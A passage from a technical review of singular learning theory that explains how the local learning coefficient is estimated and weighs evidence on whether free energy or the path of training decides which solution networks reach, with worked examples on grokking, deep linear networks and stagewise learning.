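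Chen and colleagues found such a switch in their toy network. The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon but a higher LLC, and they calculated that the posterior should move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about n = 600. Because the formula is exact only in the limit of large n, they checked this by drawing samples from the posterior for ten data sets at each size, and saw the change between 600 and 700. Below about 400 examples, they could not classify the samples reliably, and they doubt that the formula applies there.

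The amount of data is only one possible control parameter. In a 2021 master's thesis, Liam Carroll kept it fixed and changed the function to be learned. The target was a network with two ReLU neurons, which Carroll gradually rotated until a single neuron could represent the same function. The model also had two neurons, and it could use both, with nine effective parameters, or effectively only one, with five. At first, the one-neuron region fitted the target badly. As the rotation improved its fit, the posterior switched to that region, and by the end almost none of the posterior remained in the two-neuron region. This is a first-order transition because the posterior could switch without either region moving. A prior that favours small weights may have helped the one-neuron region, but the result also held with a flatter prior, under which the sampler was less stable.

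A continuous, or second-order, transition occurs when two minima merge. The loss (w − a)²(w + a)⁴ has one minimum at a, with an LLC of ½, and another at −a, with an LLC of ¼. As a shrinks to zero, the minima merge and the loss becomes w⁶, whose minimum has an LLC of 1/6. Carroll also describes a second-order transition in a network with three neurons whose slopes cancel in the middle of the input space when a control parameter equals 1. Only at that value does reversing the direction of all three neurons leave the function unchanged, which makes the reversed arrangement an exact solution. This use of "second-order" is looser than in the first example, because the two arrangements are in different places in weight space.

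The strict definition of the LLC also excludes ReLU networks, because their loss is not analytic. Watanabe has proved a bound on their free energy that uses the number of parameters in the smallest network able to compute the same function.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead use a sampler that visits weights near the trained ones, and they measure how much the loss rises on average. If the sampler visits weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβL), the volume law implies that the excess loss t has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) · exp(−nβt), with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ therefore gives λ.

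The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the training loss L(w*) at the trained weights w*.
2. Start the sampler at w* and repeat the update below many times.
3. Discard the early samples, until the loss has stopped rising.
4. Average the loss over the remaining samples, subtract L(w*), and multiply by nβ.

Each update is

w → w + (s/2) · [−nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise,

where s is the step size and L_B is the loss on a random batch. The noise has variance s in every direction. This is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is essentially SGD with added noise.

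Lau and colleagues set the inverse temperature β to 1/ln n, which makes the sampler much hotter than the posterior, where β = 1. At this temperature, n times the average loss is about nL* + λ ln n, which matches the two main terms of the free energy. A confinement term of strength γ pulls the sampler back towards w*, so it explores only one region.

For example, with 10,000 training examples, nβ is 10,000/9.21, or about 1,086. If the loss is 0.050 at the trained weights and averages 0.062 over the samples, the estimate is 1,086 × 0.012, or about 13.

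Several things can go wrong, according to Lau and colleagues:

| Problem | Effect |
|---|---|
| Steps too small, or too few of them | The sampler has not spread out, so the estimate is too low |
| Steps too large | The estimate is too high, or the calculation fails |
| γ too small | The sampler may find a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative |
| γ too large | The pull drowns out the loss, so the estimate no longer reflects its shape |
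| Trained weights not near a local minimum | The estimate can be negative |

They recommend a γ between 1 and 10, and discarded the first 90% of the samples in their own experiments. The LLC refers to a region with a sharp edge, but the sampler uses a gradual pull, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the two give the same coefficient.

They tested the method on more than 500 random deep linear networks, with about a thousand to a hundred million weights, and the estimates closely matched Aoyagi's exact values. No exact values are available for other large networks, so researchers mostly compare estimates made with identical sampler settings. These comparisons can be useful even when the estimates are wrong. In Chen and colleagues' toy network, some estimates were negative, but they still ranked the solutions correctly.

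### What the theory leaves out

The LLC measures how hard a function is for a particular network to represent, which is not always how complicated the function is. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x).

Suppose a model has one weight w and computes a simple rule f₁ at w = 1 and a random lookup table f₂ at w = 0. If the rule is correct, the squared error grows quadratically around w = 1, so the local learning coefficient (LLC) is ½. If the table is correct, the error grows as w¹⁶ around w = 0, so the LLC is only 1/16. By this measure, the lookup table is simpler. The researchers who devised this example consider it contrived and think the LLC may track simplicity better in real networks, but that needs evidence. A preference for low LLC therefore does not by itself explain why networks learn general rules.

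The free energy formula also applies to a fixed region of weight space as the number of examples, n, grows. A memorising network has to store every new example, so its solution for 1,000 examples is in a different place in weight space from its solution for 2,000. The two rules in the bracket task are easier to compare because each rule stays the same however many strings the network sees.

Above all, n is the number of examples, not the number of training steps. In most grokking experiments, the data set is fixed while the weights change, so a posterior that depends only on the data would not change. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced n with training steps, but they needed a fitted exponent to do so.

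### From the posterior to SGD

Papers that support the theory acknowledge this gap. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes that most SLT results concern Bayesian inference, and that SGD does not necessarily find the weights most probable under the posterior. *Patterning* calls the correspondence between the two a hypothesis rather than a theorem. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says that the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its connection to the stages of SGD training is conjectural. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) surveys subjects where mathematicians could help, including the question of which algorithm training selects among the many that fit the data.

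Much of the current work needs only a weak link between the Bayesian posterior and SGD. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of a trained network as a "local Bayesian model" and uses it to study the network. This requires the posterior to be informative about weights that SGD has already found, however SGD reached them. Lee and colleagues go further by modelling the whole training run as an idealised Bayesian process and testing the model's predictions on real networks.

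A stronger argument is that noise can push weights towards solutions with a low LLC. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied gradient descent with equal noise in every direction, starting from weights with zero loss. For example, the loss w₁⁴w₂² is zero on both axes. The LLC is ½ at a point on the w₁ axis and ¼ at a point on the w₂ axis.

Suppose the weights start on the w₁ axis. Noise repeatedly pushes them slightly off it, where the loss is just above zero and decreases as w₁ moves towards zero. The average effect is a drift of about −2/w₁, which gets stronger as w₁ shrinks. The weights eventually reach the w₂ axis and stay there. Larsson's results suggest that weights generally behave this way, moving through sets of ever lower LLC until they reach the lowest one they can get to without leaving zero loss.

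This gives a mechanism for preferring simple solutions without using Bayes' rule. But Larsson did not prove that the full process converges to this behaviour, and the theory assumes an analytic loss and equal noise in all directions. Chaudhari and Soatto found that real SGD noise is very uneven across directions. The mechanism also requires a connected path of equally good solutions, so it doesn't apply to two solutions with a barrier between them.

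Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, start from SGD instead, modeling its late stages as diffusion through a porous material in which the LLC helps determine how freely the weights can move. Earlier derivations of a Bayesian steady state assumed bowl-shaped minima, which neural networks generally lack. Hennick and De Baerdemacker drop that assumption and find that SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior (one at a different temperature), adjusted for which weights SGD can reach. They assume large batches and an LLC that is roughly constant across the region.

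If the steady state has the simple form exp(−L/T), 1/T replaces n in the free energy formula. The switch in the second worked case would then occur at a temperature of about 1/9,118. Since the temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size, these settings would determine which solution a run settles into, with a higher temperature favouring the simpler one. The free energy view and the training-settings view could then both be right, at least for runs long enough to reach a steady state.

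Barriers are the main reason to doubt that this happens. Chen and colleagues state that Bayesian transitions and transitions during training need not be related, because two regions may be far apart or separated by high loss. In their own network, the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon, but they never saw an SGD run do so. They hypothesize only that a Bayesian transition underlies each transition that does occur in training. Their calculations supported this for most of the training transitions they saw but were inconclusive for two.

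Differences between seeds are also hard to explain if SGD samples from the posterior. For 70% of runs to end in one region and 30% in another, the two free energies would have to differ by only about 0.85. With 1,000 examples, a difference of 1 in the LLC adds 6.9 to the free energy difference, which corresponds to odds of a thousand to one. Mixed outcomes should therefore be rare and confined to narrow bands near a transition, yet the deeper bracket networks gave mixed outcomes at ordinary settings. Supporters can reply that each run reaches equilibrium only within the region it enters. The LLC could then still describe each region, but free energy would no longer determine which region a run ends in.

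## The view that the path of training decides the phase

If a run reaches equilibrium only within the region it enters, its history must explain why it entered that region. On the fourth view, the settings, the data and the free energies determine which solutions are available, and the path of training determines which one the run reaches. The path depends on the starting weights, when the experimenter changes a setting, and which barriers the noise can carry the run across. Two runs with the same data and final settings could therefore end in different phases.

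### Branches from a single run

In *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot (2023) produced such a case using matrix completion, where a network fills in the missing entries of a table of numbers. Suppose the rows of a small table are (1, 2) and (2, ?). Filling in 4 makes the second row a multiple of the first, so the table has rank 1. Any other number also fits the known entries but gives the table rank 2. Wang and Jacot used a deep linear network, which multiplies its weight matrices together. When such a network has three or more layers, weight decay can create separate local minima for solutions of different rank.

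They trained one network with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.2, and at several points branched off copies that continued with a weight decay of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.02. At around step 2,000, the main run jumped to rank 1. Copies made after the jump got the missing entry right, while earlier copies got it wrong. All the copies had the same data and settings, so the difference came from where on the path they started.

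### Is grokking a phase transition or a slow relaxation?

Grokking may be a similar case, since the network memorises first and generalises much later, with no change in the settings. Researchers disagree about what causes the delay.

Rubin and colleagues describe grokking as a first-order transition. Their order parameter is the overlap between a single neuron's incoming weights and a direction that matters for the task. They calculated three phases for networks at equilibrium. In the first, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. In the second, some neurons have specialised, and in the third, all of them have. Rubin and colleagues compare the second phase to droplets forming in water vapour. Specialised neurons lower the error that caused them to specialise, just as droplets lower the pressure that caused them to form. The specialised and unspecialised states can therefore stay equally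 probable over a range of settings.

In one of their two models, the target depends on the inputs through a linear term and a small cubic term. The settings combine into a single number,

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, N the number of neurons, σ² the strength of the noise, and σ_a² sets the typical size of the output weights before training. Specialised neurons should appear once u reaches about 30.2. With 3,000 examples, 150 inputs, 700 neurons and σ_a² = 8/700, this happens when the noise falls to about 0.18. Trained networks did begin to learn the cubic term near that value, and the change became sharper as Rubin and colleagues scaled the model up.

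The calculation predicts where the equilibrium lies, but not how long a run takes to reach it. It also leaves out the gap between training and test performance. In the version for modular addition, the network trains on the whole table, so there are no held-out sums. A first-order transition could explain a long delay if the memorising state were metastable, but Rubin and colleagues did not calculate how long a run would take to escape that state.

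In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) reject the first-order account. Glass forms when a liquid cools so fast that its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement, which then relaxes very slowly towards a more stable one. They argue that memorising corresponds to the fast cooling and generalising to the slow relaxation.

They tested this by measuring entropy,

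S = ln V(training loss, test accuracy),

where V is the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. If settings with intermediate accuracy were much rarer than those at either end, a run would have to find its way through a bottleneck. This would be an entropy barrier. Ordinary sampling rarely visits rare settings, so Zhang and colleagues used a method that keeps a running estimate of S and pushes the weights away from combinations of loss and accuracy it has already visited often. Eventually it spends about equal time on every combination, and the running estimate approaches the true entropy, up to a constant.

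They applied the method to one-layer transformers that learn arithmetic modulo 67 with half the table held out. They found no entropy barrier between memorising and generalising. During ordinary training, entropy was far below the maximum available at the same training loss. The gap was much smaller when they fixed the overall size of the weights at a value known to prevent grokking.

Zhang and colleagues then built an optimiser, WanD, on the same principle as the sampler. On modular addition it took about as long as AdamW, a common variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. But it generalised with almost no delay, and it often found solutions with large weights, so shrinking the weights is not the only route to generalisation. A follow-up, *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), stresses that AdamW stays in a low-entropy region for a long time even though generalising states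 are accessible and statistically favoured. If so, the equilibrium favours generalisation all along, and the delay comes from the path the optimiser takes.

This evidence is strong against a bottleneck in test accuracy but weaker against Rubin and colleagues' calculation. The two states in that calculation differ in how far neurons overlap with a feature, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure entropy as a function of that overlap. Measuring the total volume of all settings with the same loss and accuracy can also miss barriers between particular solutions. There may be many networks with 50% test accuracy but no easy route through them from a given memorising network.

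### Two stable states for one feature

In the third account, the barrier is in the loss. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, June 2026) attributes grokking to noise that eventually pushes a network out of a metastable state. The paper studies deep linear networks, where the barrier can be calculated.

Suppose that the data contain a feature of strength a, and the network has learned it with strength s. In a network with three layers that share the work equally, each layer contributes s^(1/3), because the three contributions multiply to give s. Weight decay penalises the square of each contribution. With weight decay λ, the regularised loss for this feature is

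ℓ(s) = ½(s − a)² + (3λ/2) · s^(2/3).

Setting the slope to zero gives

s − a + λ · s^(−1/3) = 0, or λ = (a − s) · s^(1/3).

(The loss printed in the main text lacks the factor of 3 for the number of layers and does not lead to this condition. The version in the appendix includes it.)

The right-hand side is zero at s = 0, rises to a maximum at s = a/4, and returns to zero at s = a. For any λ below this maximum, there are therefore two solutions. The larger is the learned state, and the smaller is the top of a barrier. The unlearned state, s = 0, is a local minimum with any weight decay, because s^(2/3) rises infinitely steeply at zero. With only two layers, the penalty would be proportional to s, and there would be a single minimum.

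Two values of weight decay matter. The learned state disappears at the maximum, where

λ = (3a/4) · (a/4)^(1/3),

which is about 0.351 for a feature of strength 0.8. The learned and unlearned states have the same loss when s = a/2, which happens at

λ = (a/2)^(4/3),

or about 0.295. The table follows from these formulas.

| Weight decay | Strength in the learned state | Loss, learned | Loss, unlearned | Barrier to learning |
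|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.56 | 0.233 | 0.320 | 0.006 |
| 0.295 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.022 |
| 0.320 | 0.34 | 0.340 | 0.320 | 0.028 |
| 0.351 | 0.20 | 0.360 | 0.320 | 0.040 |

If weight decay changes slowly and training has no noise, a network that has learned the feature keeps it as weight decay rises past 0.295, and loses it only at 0.351. If weight decay then falls again, the network stays at zero, even below 0.295, where the learned state is better. At a weight decay of 0.2, the network can be in either state, depending on whether weight decay rose or fell to reach that value. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis. Magnets show it too, when they stay magnetised after the field that magnetised them is removed.

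Each feature has its own barrier, so a network could get stuck several times. Ersoy and Wiesner predict that grokking happens in stages, at most one per feature, and that deeper networks take longer.

### How long the escape takes

The exponential law for thermal escape, with τ the average time, ΔE the barrier height and T the temperature, is

ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T.

If SGD noise acts like heat, the escape time grows exponentially with the ratio of batch size to learning rate. For example, if the exponential factor is 100 at one batch size, doubling the batch size at the same learning rate raises it to 10,000.

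Ersoy and Wiesner tested this on a network with 170 weights and data with two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. They prepared trapped networks by training them at a weight decay just high enough to remove one or both features, then lowered the weight decay and kept training. They repeated each experiment with 50 seeds.

| Start of the run | Time to learn both features |
|---|---|
| Random weights | About 10 epochs |
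| Prepared checkpoint with one feature | About 5,500 epochs |
| Prepared checkpoint with neither feature | More than 10,000 epochs, including over 7,000 to learn the first |

They then trained from the one-feature checkpoint at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005. The logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with batch size divided by learning rate, with an R² of 0.991. A pure power law would give an R² of about 0.91 for the same five learning rates, so the result favours the exponential form. But the batch size was 64 throughout, so the predicted dependence on batch size remains untested.

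The energies fit the theory less well. The text and the appendix give the weight decay in the trapping runs as 0.32, while a figure caption gives 0.03. According to the formulas, at 0.32 the loss is lower when the network has not learned the weaker feature, so the runs escaped from the better state to the worse one. In the experiments, the learned state disappeared at 0.36 instead of the predicted 0.351, but a corresponding shift would move the point of equal loss only to about 0.30, still below 0.32. A weight decay of 0.03 would make the learned state better, but it would also shrink the barrier to about 0.00002.

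The barrier heights also disagree. Ersoy and Wiesner report a calculated barrier of about 0.003, but their condition gives 0.028 at a weight decay of 0.32, and the slope of the fitted line implies 0.15. They attribute the excess to the many other directions in weight space. In their formula, however, the contribution of those directions to the escape time does not depend on temperature, so it would raise or lower the whole line without making it steeper. Part of the gap may come from the temperature scale, which they estimated from the gradient noise summed over all directions.

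A larger problem is that the long delays appeared only in networks that started from prepared checkpoints. Networks with random initial weights learned both features almost at once, and ordinary grokking experiments don't deliberately start the network in a trap. One further experiment, with only 25 training examples and a weight decay of 0.0025, came closer to the usual grokking pattern. The test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs, and then both fell. But this run also started with one feature missing. At such a low weight decay, the barrier for a feature of strength 0.8 is only about 10⁻⁸, so the plateau may have come from slow growth from a very small value, and the barrier may have had little effect.

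A linear network also cannot memorise random examples the way a transformer can. Ersoy and Wiesner accept this and argue that memorisation is not essential to grokking. They add that "grokking" may refer to several different processes. That seems likely, because the transformers in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* grokked while training on the whole training set at every step, without the noise from random batches.

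Varying the batch size could help distinguish the accounts. In the theory of Pracher and colleagues, the delay depends on the learning rate and the weight decay but not on the batch size. If a network instead has to cross a barrier with the help of batch noise, larger batches should make the delay much longer.

### Noise that does not act like heat

The exponential law assumes uniform noise, but SGD noise is not uniform. Huang and Deng explain that it tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, so runs escape sharp minima faster than flat ones. Some experiments also suggest that the noise includes occasional very large kicks. If so, the escape time would depend mainly on a basin's width and much less on its depth. Researchers still dispute whether the kicks come from SGD itself or from other sources, such as the uneven frequency of words in text.

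Ersoy and Wiesner respond to one version of this objection, the finding by Mori and colleagues that escape rates follow a power law. They argue that the loss near their metastable state is approximately quadratic, so the correction should not bend the straight line. The fit is consistent with this, but it covers only a tenfold range of learning rates in a very small network.

Wang and Jacot's theorem, which covers the same kind of deep linear network trained on matrix completion, is harder to reconcile with thermal escape. For small enough weight decay and learning rate, SGD can jump from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one, but the probability of jumping back is exactly zero. Thermal noise would allow jumps in both directions and favour the state with lower loss.

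The asymmetry comes from the way the layers multiply. SGD picks known entries of the table at random, and may by chance pick from only a few columns for a long time. Weight decay then shrinks the weights for the other columns, and the solution loses rank. A lost feature is hard to restore because the data's gradient on each layer is multiplied by the nearly zero weights of the other layers. The gradient noise shrinks for the same reason, so little of it is left to push the feature back up.

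Ersoy and Wiesner measured escapes from one feature to two, the direction that the theorem rules out. Their weight decay of 0.32 may be too large for the theorem to apply. They list Wang and Jacot's paper in their references but do not discuss the conflict. The theorem also relies on SGD drawing examples independently at each step, whereas most training goes through the data in a shuffled order. Wang and Jacot say that the average waiting time for a jump can be absurdly long. In one comparison, all five of their four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, and none of the five three-layer networks did.

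The path view does not require thermal noise, however. If some jumps go only one way, history matters even more, because a network that loses a feature will not recover it no matter how long it trains. But without thermal noise, escape times are harder to predict from barrier heights alone.

### When to apply weight decay

The experiments so far put networks on different paths by starting them in different places, but changing a setting during the run can also do this. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (May 2026), Ali tested whether the timing of weight decay determines which solution a transformer learns. This single-author study is small. The experiments took about 20 hours of processor time in total, and most conditions had only three seeds.

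The task uses 16 keys and eight symbols, and each symbol stands for a fixed random reshuffling of the keys. The network receives a key and two symbols, and must apply the first reshuffling and then the second. Ali trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of symbols and tested on the other 19. A network that memorises what each pair does will fail on the new pairs, but one that composes the two reshufflings will get them right.

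Ali first kept the weight decay constant during each run and mapped OOD accuracy on a 6 by 6 grid of weight decays and initial weight scales γ, where a larger γ means larger initial weights. The two-layer transformers did well only in a narrow band, at weight decays of 0.0003 and 0.001. The highest average accuracy was 0.90, at γ = 0.8 and a weight decay of 0.001. Without weight decay, accuracy was between 0.13 and 0.17 at every scale. Ali calls this chance level, although guessing among 16 keys would give about 0.06. With a weight decay of 0.003 or more, accuracy was just as low for γ of 0.7 and above.

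The next experiment kept γ at 0.8 and applied weight decay for only 5,000 of the 20,000 steps. The strength was 0.004, so the total matched that of a run with weight decay of 0.001 throughout.

| Steps with weight decay | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.93 |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.74 |
| All, at a quarter of the strength | 0.91 |

Weight decay during 25% of training therefore worked about as well as weight decay throughout, with accuracies of 0.93 and 0.91. This comparison is only rough, because constant weight decay reached just 0.77 in another experiment with the same settings. The difference between early and later windows is much larger. When Ali applied the same total weight decay within 2,000 steps, accuracy was 0.10 for an early window, 0.85 for a middle one and 0.50 for a late one.

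The early border is sharp. Accuracy was 0.15 when the 5,000-step window began at step 0, 0.61 when it began at step 100, and 0.93 when it began at step 400. Ali explains this with a simplified model in which memorising and composing develop at different speeds. Each memorised pair has its own weights, which learn at a rate that does not depend on γ. Composing depends on the product of two shared matrices, so its rate is proportional to γ². Weight decay should help only after the network has started memorising and before composing has fallen too far behind. Before that, according to Ali, it shrinks both kinds of weights equally and has no effect.

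The results do not quite fit this explanation. If weight decay had no effect during the first 400 steps, a window from 0 to 5,000 should work about as well as one from 400 to 5,400, since the two overlap almost entirely, but only the second works. It seems more likely that strong weight decay at the very start does damage. The strength of 0.004 lies in the range where constant weight decay ruined runs in the grid, while the weaker constant value of 0.001 did no harm early on. The size of the effect is also odd. By the printed update rule, the whole window would shrink the weights by only about 6%, so either the outcome is extremely sensitive or the code applied weight decay in some other way.

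Ali also trained 12 seeds at each of four initial scales, with the window in a good position. At γ = 1.1, all 12 networks learned to compose, with accuracies of at least 0.84. At γ = 0.5, eight of 12 scored above 0.5 and the other four stayed between 0.18 and 0.27. Some networks with small initial weights reached 0.99, so the composing solution was available but harder to reach. Earlier maps with constant settings had suggested that smaller initial weights favour composing. Ali's result suggests that they also make success less reliable, at least within a fixed training time.

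The early window also failed in other set-ups. In four-layer transformers, middle windows averaged about 0.50, compared with 0.10 for the early window and 0.15 for constant weight decay. Results varied widely between seeds. Of nine runs with middle windows, four scored at least 0.65 and two below 0.20. With SGD in place of AdamW, the two-layer networks reached 0.99 with a middle window, 0.32 with an early one and 0.52 with constant weight decay.

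To see whether the outcome is visible early, Ali measured condensation a fifth of the way through training. The condensation index is

(Σσ)² / Σσ²,

where the σ are the singular values of an attention layer's value matrix, which describe how strongly it acts in different directions. The index is 1 if a single direction dominates and 64 if all 64 directions are equally strong. Over 40 runs, it averaged 42 without weight decay, 33 at a weight decay of 0.001 and 22 at 0.01. The corresponding accuracies were 0.14, 0.93 and 0.11. Networks that composed well were therefore moderately condensed, in a band from about 28 to 36, and more condensation was not better. These runs differed only in seed and weight decay, however, so the index may mainly reflect the weight decay that Ali had chosen.

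The window did not carry over to two other tasks. One was SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Ali used a version where training includes "jump" on its own but never in a longer command. No weight decay schedule produced a fully correct sequence for any test command. Ali concludes that timing can select a solution only if the network can reach it.

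On addition modulo 67, networks trained with constant weight decay generalised after about 700 steps. When weight decay was limited to a window that began a tenth of the way through training, they took about 3,500 steps but still reached nearly 100% accuracy. Timing changed when these networks generalised but not whether they did, which suggests a slow approach to a single final solution more than a choice between two lasting ones.

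## Does the local learning coefficient predict which solution training finds?

If the free-energy view is right, training should favour the simpler of two solutions that fit equally well, where simpler means having a lower local learning coefficient (LLC). On the path view, the LLC may describe a solution well without determining whether a run reaches it.

Most of the evidence comes from tracking the LLC during ordinary training. This can show that the LLC changes when the network changes, which is consistent with both views. Changing the LLC of a solution and then retraining is a better test, but very few experiments have done it.

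### Polygons in a toy network

In the toy network of Chen and colleagues, each of the six inputs has its own arrow in the plane of the two hidden units. Good solutions arrange the arrows as a regular polygon, sometimes leaving an input out. Chen and colleagues calculated the exact LLC and loss of three solutions:

| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, ignoring the sixth input | 7 | 0.0687 |
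| Pentagon, always guessing the sixth input's average | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 examples, starting near a square so that runs would pass through several solutions. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. They call this pattern "opposing staircases". Another 400 runs, started from samples of the posterior for 100 examples, also stalled at the loss levels of known solutions. One route led from variants of the square to the pentagon, and then to the pentagon that outputs the average.

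The posterior should also move towards lower loss and higher LLC as the number of examples grows, so the staircases fit the free-energy view. But they fit other theories too. In deep linear networks, gradient descent learns strong features first and weaker ones later, so its solutions become more complex without any Bayesian selection.

The table allows a stricter test, because the hexagon has the same LLC as the guessing pentagon and a lower loss. With 1,000 examples, the difference in loss adds 13.6 to the pentagon's free energy, which gives odds of about 800,000 to 1 in favour of the hexagon, ignoring constant factors. Yet some runs moved to the guessing pentagon, and none of the transitions that Chen and colleagues list ends at the hexagon. They suggest that the step from pentagon to hexagon may be possible but very unlikely at any given moment, which is what we would expect on the path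 view if a barrier separates the two.

The constant factors also matter in a network this small. The LLCs and losses alone imply that the posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 445 examples, whereas Chen and colleagues' figure, which includes the constant factors, is about 600.

### Stages in language models and reinforcement learning

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They smoothed the curve of LLC estimates and used its plateaus to divide training into five stages. Then they looked for changes in the network during each stage, and found them in the first four:

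| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learns which token (word or part of a word) tends to follow each token |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens, and starts to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms induction heads, which continue a sequence seen earlier in the text |

Other seeds gave similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues also divided training into stages for a small transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its input. The LLC revealed stage boundaries that statistics based on the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures of the loss, did not. This suggests that the LLC can detect internal changes even when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. It doesn't show that the LLC causes those changes, a question Hoogland and colleagues leave to future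 work.

Falls in the LLC are harder to explain. The LLC fell in the language model while the previous-token heads were forming, and in the regression model during two late stages. Moving to a lower LLC at the same loss would reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that theory does not yet fully explain these stages. As its LLC fell, the regression model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, so a lower LLC did not mean a more general rule. Many weights in the model's normalisation layers had gone to zero, which left the output insensitive to other weights.

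*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues trained a network to guide a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. Reaching the cheese after T steps earned a reward of γ^(T−1), so shorter routes earned more. The main experiment used γ = 0.98 and placed the cheese in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. They measured performance by regret, the gap between the best possible expected reward and the agent's.

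| Behaviour | Average LLC over 25 runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell sharply at each change of behaviour while the LLC rose. In the theory, the posterior switches between two policies when

n / ln n = Δλ / ΔG,

where n is the number of episodes, Δλ the difference in LLC and ΔG the difference in regret. For the first change Δλ is about 98. If ΔG were 0.1, the switch would come at about 8,900 episodes, and if it were 0.05, at about 19,400. Making the better policy less valuable should therefore delay the switch. Raising γ towards 1 does this, since long routes then cost less, and the agents did take longer to reach the second behaviour. At γ = 0.99, in the two settings where the cheese was most often in a random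 place, they skipped it altogether. Ordinary gradient descent would also learn more slowly from a smaller difference in reward, however, so the delay does not favour either view.

In every run, the LLC drifted down once the agent had learned to go straight to the cheese, even though its behaviour hardly changed. The drift fits the mechanism Larsson studied, in which noise moves the weights along a connected set of equally good solutions towards lower LLC. It is evidence that SGD tends towards lower LLC within a region, but the two views differ on which region SGD ends up in.

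### Grokking

The free-energy view should suit grokking, since the training loss is already low when the network starts to generalise. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo a prime p. Each network had one hidden layer of neurons that square their inputs. The main experiment used 1,024 hidden neurons, p = 53 and 100 seeds. They estimated the LLC from the training data alone.

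Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once. The LLC then rose to a peak, and fell as accuracy on held-out sums rose. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a complex memorising region to a simpler generalising one. They attribute the timing of the move to the dynamics of training, and do not claim that the LLC determines it.

They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions. It followed the LLC closely until the end of grokking, peaking before the network generalised and falling afterwards. The LLC then kept falling towards a plateau while the trace rose. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was freeing some directions in weight space while making the loss steeper in the others. The LLC therefore gave information about the finished network that the trace did not, though it added little to the simpler measure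 during the transition.

Their formulas do not support the claim that the generalising solution is simpler. For p = 53 and K = 1,024 hidden neurons, they give the following values.

| Solution | Formula for the LLC | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, with the hidden weights frozen | Between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| Generalising, with all weights free | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |

The two formulas include different weights. The one for the memorising solution includes only the output weights, assuming that the hidden weights barely move while the network memorises, whereas the one for the generalising solution also includes the hidden weights. Each neuron has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones, and one of these 3p directions only rescales the neuron without changing the output. Taken literally, the formulas make the generalising solution between 3 and 29 times as complex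 as the memorising one, so the LLC should rise during grokking, not fall. But if the hidden weights counted in the memorising solution too, its LLC could be much higher.

The second value may also be too high. Cullen and colleagues point out that a trained network may have fewer distinct neurons than its width, in which case the smaller number replaces K. With p = 53, each distinct neuron adds 79 to the LLC. The generalising solution's LLC would fall below the top of the memorising range only if it had 343 or fewer distinct neurons, and below the bottom only if it had 35 or fewer. In their experiments, the final LLC grew linearly with width, which they take as a sign that wide networks are not just small ones with spare neurons. But the LLC could also grow linearly if a fixed fraction of the neurons were distinct.

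Counting the network's outputs suggests that an LLC of 80,896 is too high. The task has 2,809 possible inputs with 53 outputs each, so the loss depends on at most 148,877 numbers. At a smooth solution, which the formula assumes, each number can constrain at most one direction in weight space, so the LLC cannot exceed half the total, or about 74,400. The training set contains only some of these inputs, so its limit is lower.

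The formulas predict that the final LLC grows linearly with p and with K, and the experimental results match. The evidence that the network becomes simpler as it generalises comes only from the measured curve, in which the LLC falls together with the held-out error. The curve doesn't show that training found this solution because its LLC is lower.

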